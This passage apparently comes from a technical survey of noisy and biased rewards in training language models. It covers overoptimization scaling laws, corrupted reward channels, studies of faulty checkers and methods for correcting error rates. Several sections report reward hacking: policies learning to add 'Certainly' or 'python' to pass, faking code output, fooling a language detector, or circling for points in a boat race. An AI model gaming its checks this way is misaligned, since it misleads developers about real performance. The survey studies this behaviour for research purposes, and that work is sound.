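$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r+e-b)\,u\big]=\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r]+\mathbb{E}\big[e(y)\,u\big]=\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r]+\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[e].$$

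Noise that is drawn afresh each time an answer is scored averages out. A fixed error remains, and it is harmless only if it is the same for every answer, because it then acts like a baseline. If the error differs between answers, the policy is trained to maximize the true reward plus the error.

A small gradient step of size $\alpha$ on the noisy reward changes the average true reward by about $\alpha(\|g\|^2+g\cdot h)$, where $g$ is the gradient of the average true reward and $h$ is the gradient of the average error. Early in training, $g$ is often large and the first term dominates. As the policy runs out of easy improvements, $g$ shrinks, and $\|g\|^2$ shrinks faster than $g\cdot h$. If $g\cdot h$ is negative, the true reward can rise for a while and then fall once $g\cdot h$ outweighs $\|g\|^2$.

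### A rare error that training makes common

Suppose a policy gives an ordinary answer 89.9% of the time, a good one 10% of the time and a bad one 0.1% of the time. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and −1. The reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the bad answer a 2. The best policy under a KL penalty has an exact formula, so we can control how hard the policy optimises the score by changing the penalty's strength $\beta$.

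| $\beta$ | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | Share of bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.6% |
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 3% |
| 1/3 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 12% |
| 1/4 | 1.22 | 0.27 | 32% |
| 1/5 | 1.56 | −0.19 | 58% |

The proxy reward rises throughout, so a developer who watches only the training curve sees steady progress.

An ordinary test of the reward model could easily miss this. The model's average error on the starting policy's answers is only 0.003, and a sample of 1,000 of those answers has a 37% chance of containing no bad one. Yet with no penalty, the policy ends up giving only the bad answer, and its regret (lost true reward) is 2, the largest possible value here.

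More generally, if the average size of the error on the training data is $\varepsilon$, the error on an answer with probability $D(y)$ in those data can be as large as $\varepsilon/D(y)$. However small $\varepsilon$ is, the error on a rare enough answer can be large enough to rank it first. Low training error therefore guarantees low regret only if $\varepsilon$ is small compared with the probability of the rarest answer the policy could learn to give. This is practically impossible for a language model because it has so many possible answers.

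*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites a related proof by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023). The proof shows that a policy trained on a plainly fitted reward model can fail even in a setting where the fit converges to the true reward with more comparisons.

### Corrupted reward channels

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) presented an early theory of such errors. In one of its examples, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, which scored well but lost every race. The paper describes such cases with a true reward for each state of the environment and a corruption function that turns it into the reward the agent observes. The function can depend on the state, so the observed reward may be wrong on average.

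Without further assumptions, no agent can guarantee good performance when rewards are corrupted. Every environment has a mirror image in which each true reward $r$ becomes $1-r$ and the corruption changes so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent behaves the same way in both, so whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. Everitt and colleagues use this to show that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

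The second result assumes that at most a few states are corrupt, that the agent can move freely and stay in any state, and that most states give high rewards. Even then, two corrupt states are enough for almost the worst possible regret. If 100 states might be corrupt, the agent can lose 0.99 of a maximum reward of 1 at every step. It settles in the state that looks best, but in one environment consistent with everything it has observed, that state has the lowest true reward and the state that looked worst has the highest.

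Even an agent that knows about the corruption and tries to maximise the true reward has this problem, because it can only learn about a state's reward by visiting that state. Feedback from other states can help. If at most $q$ states are corrupt and the agent can observe a state's reward from more than $2q$ other states, a majority vote over those observations gives the right value.

These are worst cases, and an arbitrary pair of states with wrong rewards may do no harm. But the worst cases rule out any general guarantee based only on the number of such states.

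### How the true reward rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the pairs. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's score from the gold model.

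The gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these curves fitted well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and this $\beta$ is not the KL penalty. Best-of-$n$ means sampling $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. The first curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The second peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to its starting level at 2.7 times that distance. The team chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

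Larger proxy models and more comparisons raised the peak gold score, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than none. A larger policy gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues also worked out what would happen if the proxy were the true reward plus an error unrelated to it. If both follow a bell curve, an increase in the proxy score brings an expected increase in the true reward equal to that increase times

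$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}.$$

If the error and the true reward have equal variances, half of every gain in measured reward is real. Although this kind of error is fixed for each answer, it only wastes some of the optimisation and can't make the true reward fall. The observed fall must therefore have another cause, such as errors with more extreme values or errors that get worse for the kinds of answers the policy is moving towards. The error on the bad answer in the example above has both properties.

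*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, so removing the separate reward model does not prevent overoptimization. It measured performance by GPT-4-judged win rates instead of the gold score. A simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the logarithm in the formula may not mean much.

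Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data quantity. Aouad and colleagues propose that the best achievable gain grows like $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed. The logarithm arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the expected maximum of $m$ draws from a bell curve grows only like $\sqrt{2\log m}$.

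They tested the rule with 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score for their smallest proxy model, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$. But $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and did slightly better when they made the labels noisy. Either way, the gain grows slowly as the number of comparisons increases. If it is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 40%. The experiments used best-of-$n$ and a reweighting of sampled answers, so they don't show whether the rule holds when a policy trains on the proxy.

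Their theory also suggests why real reward models do worse than necessary. The proof that the gain is achievable uses the best possible estimate of the true reward, given the comparisons, as the proxy. The policy's expected proxy and true rewards are then equal, so further optimisation can't lower the true reward on average. If the true reward does fall on average, the reward model is overconfident about answers that the comparisons provide little information about.

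### When mistakes cluster in the labels

Some of that misplaced confidence can come from the labels. Li, Kethireddy and Das (*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) kept the share of wrong labels fixed and changed which labels were wrong. They trained simulated robots on reward models fitted to comparisons between pairs of short behaviour clips. The table shows the final true reward with 30% of labels flipped, averaged over five runs.

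| Which comparisons tend to be wrong | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, at random | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Those between similar clips | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Those the reward model finds closest | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| A mixture of these two patterns | 369 | 295 | 156 |

On HalfCheetah and Quadruped, all three error patterns hurt performance more than random flips did. On Walker, none of them hurt it more, and two hurt it less. Standard deviations across runs were mostly between 100 and 230, so only the larger differences are informative. All the runs used a method meant to filter out wrong labels, which assumes that mistakes are random. Methods without a filter often did better.

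Mistakes in comparing similar clips can do little harm because the two clips deserve similar rewards anyway. Li and colleagues found this when they used a small vision-language model to label comparisons for a pole-balancing task. The model's labels were wrong 45.8% of the time, mostly on nearly identical images, and the agent scored −201 (closer to zero is better). When labels were flipped at random at the same rate, the agent scored −2,237. In a harder robot football task, neither the model's labels nor the randomly flipped ones produced a working policy.

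### Delay, plateau or collapse

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for automatic checks. The researchers chose arithmetic problems that can be checked exactly, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and deliberately added errors to the checker. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, using four answers to each of 64 questions per step. The table shows the share of 500 new problems that the models solved in one attempt.

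| Error in the checker | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Fails correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
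| Passes anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The random errors and the format error mainly delayed learning, though the OLMo model was still well behind after 500 steps when the checker marked half of its correct answers wrong. Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm because the policy could learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the checker marked every English answer wrong, which at first meant nearly all answers. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repeated words that fooled the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. But if a checker marks every answer to some class of questions wrong, the policy can't avoid the errors and learns nothing from those questions.

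Systematic false positives led to plateaus or collapse. When the checker accepted near misses, almost every wrong answer passed by about step 50, so all the answers in a group had the same reward and learning stalled. When the checker rewarded the word "Certainly", the policy put it at the start of mostly sound reasoning, and learning stalled similarly. When the checker rewarded "python", the policy wrote imitation code followed by an invented output. Even with 16 attempts per problem, the trained Qwen model solved only 4.0% of problems, compared with 86.2% before training.

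Youden's $J$ predicts the effect of random flips, but it is misleading for systematic errors if a developer measures it before training. A checker that passes every correct answer, and also any wrong answer containing a rare word, has a $J$ near 1 at first because few wrong answers contain the word. Once the policy always uses the word, every wrong answer passes and $J$ falls to 0, even though the checker's rule hasn't changed.

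Egashira and colleagues then looked for what separates a plateau from a collapse. They trained OLMo with 51 different three-word triggers, each of which initially appeared in 5% to 15% of its answers. For each trigger, they also calculated a "conditional advantage", the average advantage that answers containing it would have had under the exact checker. A positive value means that those answers tend to be better than the rest. Four of the triggers show the pattern:

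| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |

Frequent trigger phrases that accompanied bad answers made the policy collapse, and in one case it ended up repeating its instructions. Trigger phrases that accompanied good answers led to a plateau, even when they were rare, because they spread along with correct reasoning. Rare ones that accompanied bad answers usually died out.

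This last result needs an explanation, since the faulty checker rewards every answer with the trigger. One likely reason is that the trigger adds less reward as the model becomes more accurate. When the model gets 20% of problems right without the trigger, using it raises the expected reward by 0.8. At 90% accuracy, it adds only 0.1. If the policy seldom samples the trigger, it may learn to get nearly the same reward without it before the trigger spreads.

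Making the error less consistent also helped. When the checker passed "python" answers only 80% of the time, learning was slow but neither model fully collapsed, and Qwen began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the policy didn't exploit the error at all. Even if every answer contains the trigger, $J$ is still 0.2 at the 80% rate and 0.5 at the 50% rate, so correct answers keep an advantage over wrong ones.

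Results got worse when the range of accepted near misses was halved so that the checker accepted only those that were too high, or only those that were too low. The checker made fewer errors at the start, but they all pushed the policy in the same direction.

With the exact checker used on one step in ten, training that had plateaued was only delayed. Preventing the "python" collapse required using the exact checker on half of the steps. In most cases the policy kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

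The three outcomes also appeared with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, but the effect of a given error depends on the policy. A Qwen model already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python", so that error had no effect on it, while accepting near misses usually made it collapse. These results all come from one arithmetic task with planted errors.

Checkers that developers use in practice can fail in similar ways. According to Gupta and Joshi, language models used as judges tend to err by accepting wrong answers, and some approve answers with no real content because of superficial features. In several of the studies they survey, policies learned during training to include such a feature in most of their answers.

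### Errors without a shared trigger

A policy can easily exploit a word that earns a reward on every question, but many real errors are specific to one question. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied the tests for MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. These tests always pass the same wrong programs. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 MBPP problems, using either these tests or about 100 extra tests per problem instead, and ran each version with five random seeds.

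Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests than with the extra tests, and this gap was present almost from the start. On new problems, scored with extra tests, the model trained on the original tests was 0.20 points worse, and a loss of more than 0.75 points was unlikely. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests did not grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same kinds of mistakes. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and found errors in 48%. Most of the rest failed because of faults in the extra tests.

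The policy had little to learn from these errors. When both correct and wrong programs in a group passed, they earned the same reward, so the update did not favour the wrong ones over the correct ones. The update did favour wrong programs in about 12% of the groups with any passing program, because all of the passing ones failed the extra tests. But the wrong programs had no trick in common. On the problem with the most persistent errors, all 55 were different. Two other small models gave similar results, though a larger model or a much longer run might find something to exploit.

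Wrong answer keys can do more damage. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) replaced the keys to 12,769 mathematics problems with wrong answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had produced. Trained on these keys, the same model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than when trained on correct ones, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on contest problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the right format. Averaged over the benchmarks, the drop in score grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%.

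Gupta and Joshi class these as errors that the policy cannot exploit, which is true only in a narrow sense. Each wrong key rewarded a mistake the model was already inclined to make, and the model's average training reward was 149% higher than with correct keys. On any problem with a wrong key, every correct answer fails, so $J$ is negative whenever the policy sometimes gives the keyed answer. The policy could learn the rewarded mistakes one by one, but it apparently learned no habit that ruined its answers to new problems. Its accuracy on a single attempt stayed slightly above the untrained model's, but with several attempts per problem it was up to 6.1 points lower.

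Random answer keys did more harm, leaving accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. A random number seldom matches any of the policy's answers, so most groups get no reward. But if one answer in a group of 16 matches, GRPO gives it an advantage of 3.87. This may have taught the policy to guess, but Zhu and Kang did not test that explanation.

Their last experiment used human mistakes. They checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original examples than after training on the corrected ones.

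## Can the noise be estimated and removed?

Better labels and checkers cost money, so researchers have also tried to correct noisy rewards by calculation. One method trains the policy on a prediction of the average reward. Another uses known error rates to compute a reward that is correct on average.

### Training on a predicted reward

Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a second network alongside the policy to predict the reward, using ordinary regression on the noisy rewards. They trained the policy on these predictions instead of the observed rewards. Unlike a frozen reward model, this network keeps learning from new rewards for the policy's current behavior.

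The simplest estimator is the average of the past $N$ rewards for the same action in the same situation. If each reward has noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the average has noise of variance $\sigma^2/N$. A network also combines rewards from similar situations, as the translation estimators fitted to human ratings did.

Pooling can remove real differences along with the noise. Some robot simulations penalize large forces, for example, and an estimator that doesn't take the robot's action as input may be unable to predict the penalty. In the two-answer example, an estimator that couldn't distinguish the answers would give them the same score, so $\Delta$ would be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

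Averaging also adds no information to the ratings. Suppose the estimator has 50 ratings of each of two answers, the true gap between the answers is 0.1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The estimated gap then has a standard deviation of 0.2, so the estimator ranks the worse answer first 31% of the time. A policy that learned directly from 100 such ratings also ended up worse in 31% of runs. Any advantage of the estimator must therefore come from pooling similar cases, or from steadier updates that keep noise from misdirecting training.

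Romoff and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots, using PPO and ten runs per setting. They compared it with the better of two baselines, ordinary PPO and a version whose value network also learned to predict rewards. The table shows the average gain for two kinds of noise.

| Noise level | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise with this standard deviation | −8% | +29% | +74% | +90% | +176% |
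| Share of rewards replaced by a random number | −8% | +84% | +98% | +184% | +557% |

These percentages exaggerate the largest gains because they are relative to the baseline's lead over a random policy, which is tiny when noise has stopped the baseline from learning. At the highest level of random replacement, one robot, HalfCheetah, gained 2,044%, while the other three averaged 62%. In Atari tests, a 1,883% gain in Pong was a rise from −20.4 to −15.1, and random play scores −20.7.

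The raw scores in Breakout are more convincing. Without noise, the two baselines and the estimator version all scored between 252 and 275. With noise of standard deviation 0.4, the baselines scored 6.9 and 10.9, and the estimator version scored 209.7. But the Breakout rewards had noise at every step of a long game, whereas a language model usually gets one reward per answer, so there is less accumulated noise to remove.

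The estimator makes errors, which probably explains the loss of about 8% when the rewards were clean. It also gave robots almost no average gain when 60% to 80% of their rewards were randomly set to zero, though the gain reached 105% when 95% were. Romoff and colleagues suspect that the estimator had trouble learning from so many zeros.

The method needs noise that averages to zero, or at least noise that shifts and scales every reward in the same way. Missing rewards meet this condition because they shrink all the average rewards by the same factor. But if a sensor reports too high a reward in one situation, the estimator learns the inflated value. Wang, Liu and Li (2020) raised this objection in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* and tested averaging on a pole-balancing task with biased noise, where it generally failed to produce a good policy on its own.

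### Undoing known error rates

Wang and colleagues proposed a correction for biased noise that works when the error rates are known. Let $r$ be the true reward of an answer, either 0 or 1, and $\tilde r$ the observed one. Let $f$ be the false positive rate and $m$ the false negative rate, so that $J=1-f-m$. A wrong answer passes with probability $f$ and a correct one with probability $1-m$, which equals $f+J$. The average observed reward is therefore $f+Jr$, and solving for $r$ gives the corrected reward:

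$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-f}{J}.$$

With a false positive rate of 0.3 and a false negative rate of 0.2, $J$ is 0.5. An observed reward of 1 becomes $0.7/0.5=1.4$, and an observed reward of 0 becomes $-0.3/0.5=-0.6$. A correct answer passes 80% of the time, so its corrected reward averages $0.8\times1.4-0.2\times0.6=1$. A wrong answer passes 30% of the time, so its corrected reward averages $0.3\times1.4-0.7\times0.6=0$.

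Individual corrected rewards vary more, because dividing by $J$ multiplies the variance by $1/J^2$. If the policy is right half the time, the true reward has a variance of 0.25 and the corrected reward in this example has a variance of 0.99. If both error rates are 45%, $J$ is 0.1, the corrected reward is either 5.5 or −4.5, and its variance is 25. Wang and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the number of samples that one form of Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, needs to find a good policy. That limit also grows as $1/J^2$.

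### What does the correction change?

For a language model, often very little. Subtract the group's average from each corrected reward, and $f$ cancels:

$$\hat r_i-\operatorname{mean}(\hat r)=\frac{\tilde r_i-\operatorname{mean}(\tilde r)}{J}.$$

With one pair of error rates for all questions and a mean baseline, the correction just multiplies every update by $1/J$. The signal and the noise grow by the same factor, so the signal-to-noise ratio doesn't improve. A developer could get the same result by raising the step size.

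GRPO cancels even this effect when it divides by the standard deviation. If four answers have observed rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the correction above doubles their distances from the average, from 0.75 and −0.25 to 1.5 and −0.5. But it also doubles the standard deviation, so the advantages after division are 1.73 and −0.58 with or without the correction. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues point out in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2026) that this happens with any linear correction. Adam's rescaling has a similar effect.

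The scale of the reward does matter when there is a KL penalty. In the two-answer example with $p=0.2$ and $\beta=0.5$, training with clean rewards settles at $p=0.65$. With a checker that has $J=0.5$, it settles at about 0.40, and correcting the reward brings it back to 0.65. Halving $\beta$ instead would have the same effect. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that flips also lower the accuracy at which GRPO settles under a fixed penalty, though it stays above the reference policy's.

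Rescaling the reward by a positive number also can't change which answer has the higher average reward. If the checker scores a bad answer above a good one on average, the bad answer will still have the higher average after the correction.

The correction does more when the agent controls how long an episode lasts. In Wang and colleagues' pole-balancing task, the agent earns +1 for each step that the pole stays up, for up to 200 steps. When noise turns 70% of these rewards into −1, the average observed reward is −0.4 per step, so the agent maximizes its observed reward by letting the pole fall quickly. One learning algorithm scored 11.8 with the noisy rewards and 195.2 with corrected ones.

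When rewards have more than two levels, correction can also fix a wrong ranking of answers. Suppose a mediocre answer deserves 0.5, but the checker gives it 1 in 60% of cases and 0.5 in the rest. An excellent answer deserves 1, but the checker gives it 0 half the time because of its format. The mediocre answer then averages 0.8 and the excellent one only 0.5. If bad answers always get 0, replacing an observed 1 with 2 and an observed 0.5 with −1.75 restores the correct averages of 0.5 and 1, and therefore the correct ranking.

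Wang and colleagues find such values by inverting the table of probabilities that each true reward appears as each observed one. They tested this on a pendulum swing-up task, after dividing its continuous reward into 17 levels. With a noise level of 0.3, one algorithm's average score improved from −4.52 to −1.15 (closer to zero is better). But a table with 17 levels has 272 independent probabilities, compared with two for a right-or-wrong reward.

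### Corrections for GRPO

El Mansouri and colleagues kept GRPO from cancelling the correction by subtracting the group's average from the corrected rewards and then dividing by an estimate of the true reward's standard deviation. They calculated this estimate by subtracting the noise's expected contribution from the observed variance. In most of their experiments, they used Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division.

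They first flipped correct rewards at random, so they knew the error rates exactly. The table shows some of the results with Dr. GRPO on two sets of mathematics problems.

| Model and problems | $J$ | Clean rewards | Noisy | Noisy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 0.7 | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 0.1 | 74.3% | 48.4% | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 0.7 | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
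| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 0.1 | 65.7% | 35.0% | 38.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 0.3 | 52.2% | 24.9% | 31.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 0.3 | 52.8% | 52.6% | 53.0% |

The correction helped in every case, but the result for Llama-3.2-1B at $J=0.7$ suggests that it didn't help by removing noise. The corrected run beat the run with clean rewards by more than five points, even though flipped rewards contain less information than clean ones. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularisation. A simpler possibility is that the original rewards were too small relative to the KL penalty or the step size, and dividing by $J$ happened to fix this. Retuning the penalty and step size with uncorrected rewards would test this.

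At $J=0.1$, the corrected models remained 18 and 27 points below the clean result, as expected if the correction leaves the signal-to-noise ratio unchanged. A policy that is right half the time would need about 100 times as many answers to learn as precisely as with clean rewards.

The team then used real reward models, turning their scores into right-or-wrong verdicts and estimating their error rates. On GSM8K, the correction raised accuracy by 2.3 to 6.7 points with Dr. GRPO. The largest gain, from 52.5% to 59.2%, was for Llama-3.2-1B with a reward model that passed 2% of wrong answers and failed 39% of correct ones. On programming problems, with a reward model that passed 53% of wrong answers, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

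A comparison with standard GRPO helps show how much these results vary by chance. The team corrected the rewards but let GRPO divide by the standard deviation of the corrected rewards, which by their own algebra gives the same advantages as standard GRPO. Accuracy still fell from 76.5% to 72.8% with one reward model and rose from 72.4% to 73.1% with the other. They interpret the fall as evidence that correcting only the average does harm, but two runs with the same advantages should differ only by chance or through some detail of the implementation. If chance alone can move accuracy by nearly four points, it is hard to be sure about the gains of about three points from the full correction.

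*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested two corrections. The "backward" correction uses the false positive and false negative rates to compute an unbiased reward, as Wang, Liu and Li's formula does. The "forward" correction needs only the false negative rate, and reweights the answers so that the average update points in the same direction as it would with clean rewards.

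One error rate, $m$, is enough. Suppose each passing answer gets a weight of $m$ and each failing one a weight of $m-1$. For a correct answer, the weight averages $(1-m)m+m(m-1)=0$. For a wrong one, it averages $fm+(1-f)(m-1)=-J$. On average, the update then leaves correct answers alone and makes wrong ones less probable. This is the right direction, and it doesn't require dividing by a small $J$.

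But these weights are the observed reward minus the constant $1-m$. The constant acts as a baseline, and subtracting the group's average would cancel it. Gupta and Joshi note that this is why Cai and colleagues, like El Mansouri and colleagues, apply their corrections after the group normalisation.

Cai and colleagues found that both corrections beat uncorrected training, and the forward correction converged faster and stayed stable under heavier noise. Gupta and Joshi report its largest gain for a checker that rejected correct answers in certain formats. The model scored 31.2 with the correction and 20.4 without it. Uncorrected noise also damaged abilities outside the training task. One Llama model's score on ARC-C, a test of science questions, fell from 73.9 to 43.9.

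With real checkers, the gains over an ordinary rule-based reward were only 1.2 to 2.8 points. Rule-based checkers may leave little to correct. On MATH-500, the study's checker failed 10.4% of correct answers and passed no wrong ones, so $J$ was about 0.9 and dividing by it changes the reward's scale by only 12%. A language model used as a judge passed 33.6% of wrong answers and failed 16.2% of correct ones, so its $J$ was about 0.5.

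### Agents that use a computer

Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, applied the same formula to agents that operate desktop software by clicking and typing. Desktop programs rarely report whether a task has succeeded, so a vision-language model judged each attempt from the instruction and the final screenshot. They wrote 7,560 tasks for macOS, Windows and Linux, and set aside a third of them to measure the judge's error rates on each operating system. They trained the agent with PPO on the rest and on tasks from three existing datasets. The table shows success rates on a separate benchmark for each operating system.

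| Training | macOS | Windows | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| One agent for all systems, raw reward | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| One agent for all systems, corrected reward | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| One agent per system, raw reward | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| One agent per system, corrected reward | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

The corrected reward did better in every comparison, with an average gain of 5.1 points for the agents trained on one system each and 1.6 for the agent trained on all three. The theory would suggest a larger gain for the shared agent. When an agent is trained on one system, there is only a single pair of error rates, so the correction just shifts and rescales the rewards. Training on all three could benefit more from the correction, because it can balance systems on which the judge is more and less reliable.

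The benefit may therefore have come from how PPO responds to the scale of the rewards. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that the corrected rewards change the scale of the advantages, which can affect PPO in practice even though it shouldn't matter on average. Training on the raw reward multiplied by $1/J$ would be a useful control.

### Where do the error rates come from?

Wang and colleagues estimated the noise rates during training, without any correct labels. Their method collects repeated rewards for the same action in the same situation, treats the most common one as correct, and counts how often the others disagree. It worked fairly well on Atari games, raising the total score across five games by 81% at a noise level of 0.3. But about 70% of that increase came from one game, and the score in another fell from 409 to 262.

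This approach assumes that errors vary when the agent repeats an action. A frozen reward model or a deterministic checker repeats its errors exactly, so the estimated error rate is zero. A developer needs an independent source of correct labels to find these errors.

El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the GSM8K training data, which gave them 747 correct answers. They made 747 wrong answers by changing numbers in correct ones. This takes little work, but altered numbers may be easier for a reward model to detect than the policy's own mistakes. The model's real false positive rate could then be much higher than the estimate.

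Cai and colleagues instead used a small language model to recheck some of the answers that the rule-based checker had rejected during training. Gupta and Joshi put the rechecked share at about 10%. Suppose the checker passes 400 answers and rejects 600, and a recheck of 60 rejections finds 6 correct answers. That suggests about 60 of the 600 rejections are mistaken. If all 400 passes are right, the false negative rate is $60/460$, or 13%. Rechecking during training keeps the estimate current as the policy's answers change, but the estimate depends on the second model's judgment.

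### When the estimated rates are wrong

A moderate error in the rates does little harm if the same rates apply to every question. If the developer's estimate of $J$ is 20% too low, for example, the updates are 25% too large. Errors are more dangerous when $J$ is close to zero, because the estimate can be negative, and dividing by a negative estimate reverses every update. If the true value is 0.05 and the developer estimates it from 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, the estimate is negative about 24% of the time.

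More labels reduce this risk, but the number needed grows as $1/J^2$. El Mansouri and colleagues' formula requires about 3,500 labels of each kind at $J=0.5$, and 88,000 at $J=0.1$, to guarantee with 95% confidence that the estimate is within 10% of the true value. With their own 747 labels, they could guarantee only that the estimates were within 18% to 24%. At $J=0$, where Rad and colleagues predict no learning, there is no signal to recover.

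Error rates can also change as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of a checker with no answer key, which caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. If such a checker rejected 10% of correct answers from both models, $J$ would fall from 0.58 to 0.07, and a correction that still used the original error rates would leave the average update at about an eighth of its intended size.

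Wang and colleagues changed the rates three times over 70,000 steps in a small simulated world, and their estimates adapted because the method used only recent rewards. But up-to-date estimates don't help much with an exploitable error. As the policy learns to trigger the error, $J$ falls toward zero, and the correction mostly amplifies noise. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody had tested either Cai and colleagues' or El Mansouri and colleagues' method on an exploitable false positive by September 2026.

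A single global correction does not account for error rates that vary between questions. The checker with no answer key rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of questions and 0.6% for the easiest quarter. Ignoring false positives, the reward gap between correct and wrong answers is about half as large on the hardest questions as on the easiest, both before and after a global correction. Using a separate error rate for each difficulty level could fix this, and El Mansouri and colleagues suggest it as future work.

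Wrong answer keys are harder to handle. Suppose the policy gives either the correct answer or one particular wrong answer to each question, and 20% of the keys list that wrong answer. Both error rates are then 20% overall, so $J$ is 0.6 and the correction multiplies every update by 1.67. This makes the updates 1.67 times as strong as they should be on questions with correct keys, and equally strong in the wrong direction on the rest. The average update over questions of equal difficulty is exactly right, but the update is wrong for every individual question.

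This may explain Gupta and Joshi's report that the forward correction failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys even with the true noise rates. To correct each question properly, a developer would have to know which keys were wrong, and could then simply replace them.

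## What do baselines and control variates remove?

Baselines and control variates reduce the variance of a policy's updates without changing the average update. This helps the policy improve on the reward it is given, but it doesn't fix a reward that is wrong on average. Averaging alone usually failed in Wang, Liu and Li's pole-balancing task for the same reason. Using known error rates to correct the reward does change its average.

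### What a baseline leaves behind

Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward adds the term $-b\,u$ to the update, where $u=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. If $b$ doesn't depend on the sampled answer, this term averages zero:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}[b\,u]&=b\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\sum_y\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\\&=b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.\end{aligned}$$

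Now let each rating be the true reward $r$ plus an independent error with variance $\sigma^2$. The mean squared length of the update is

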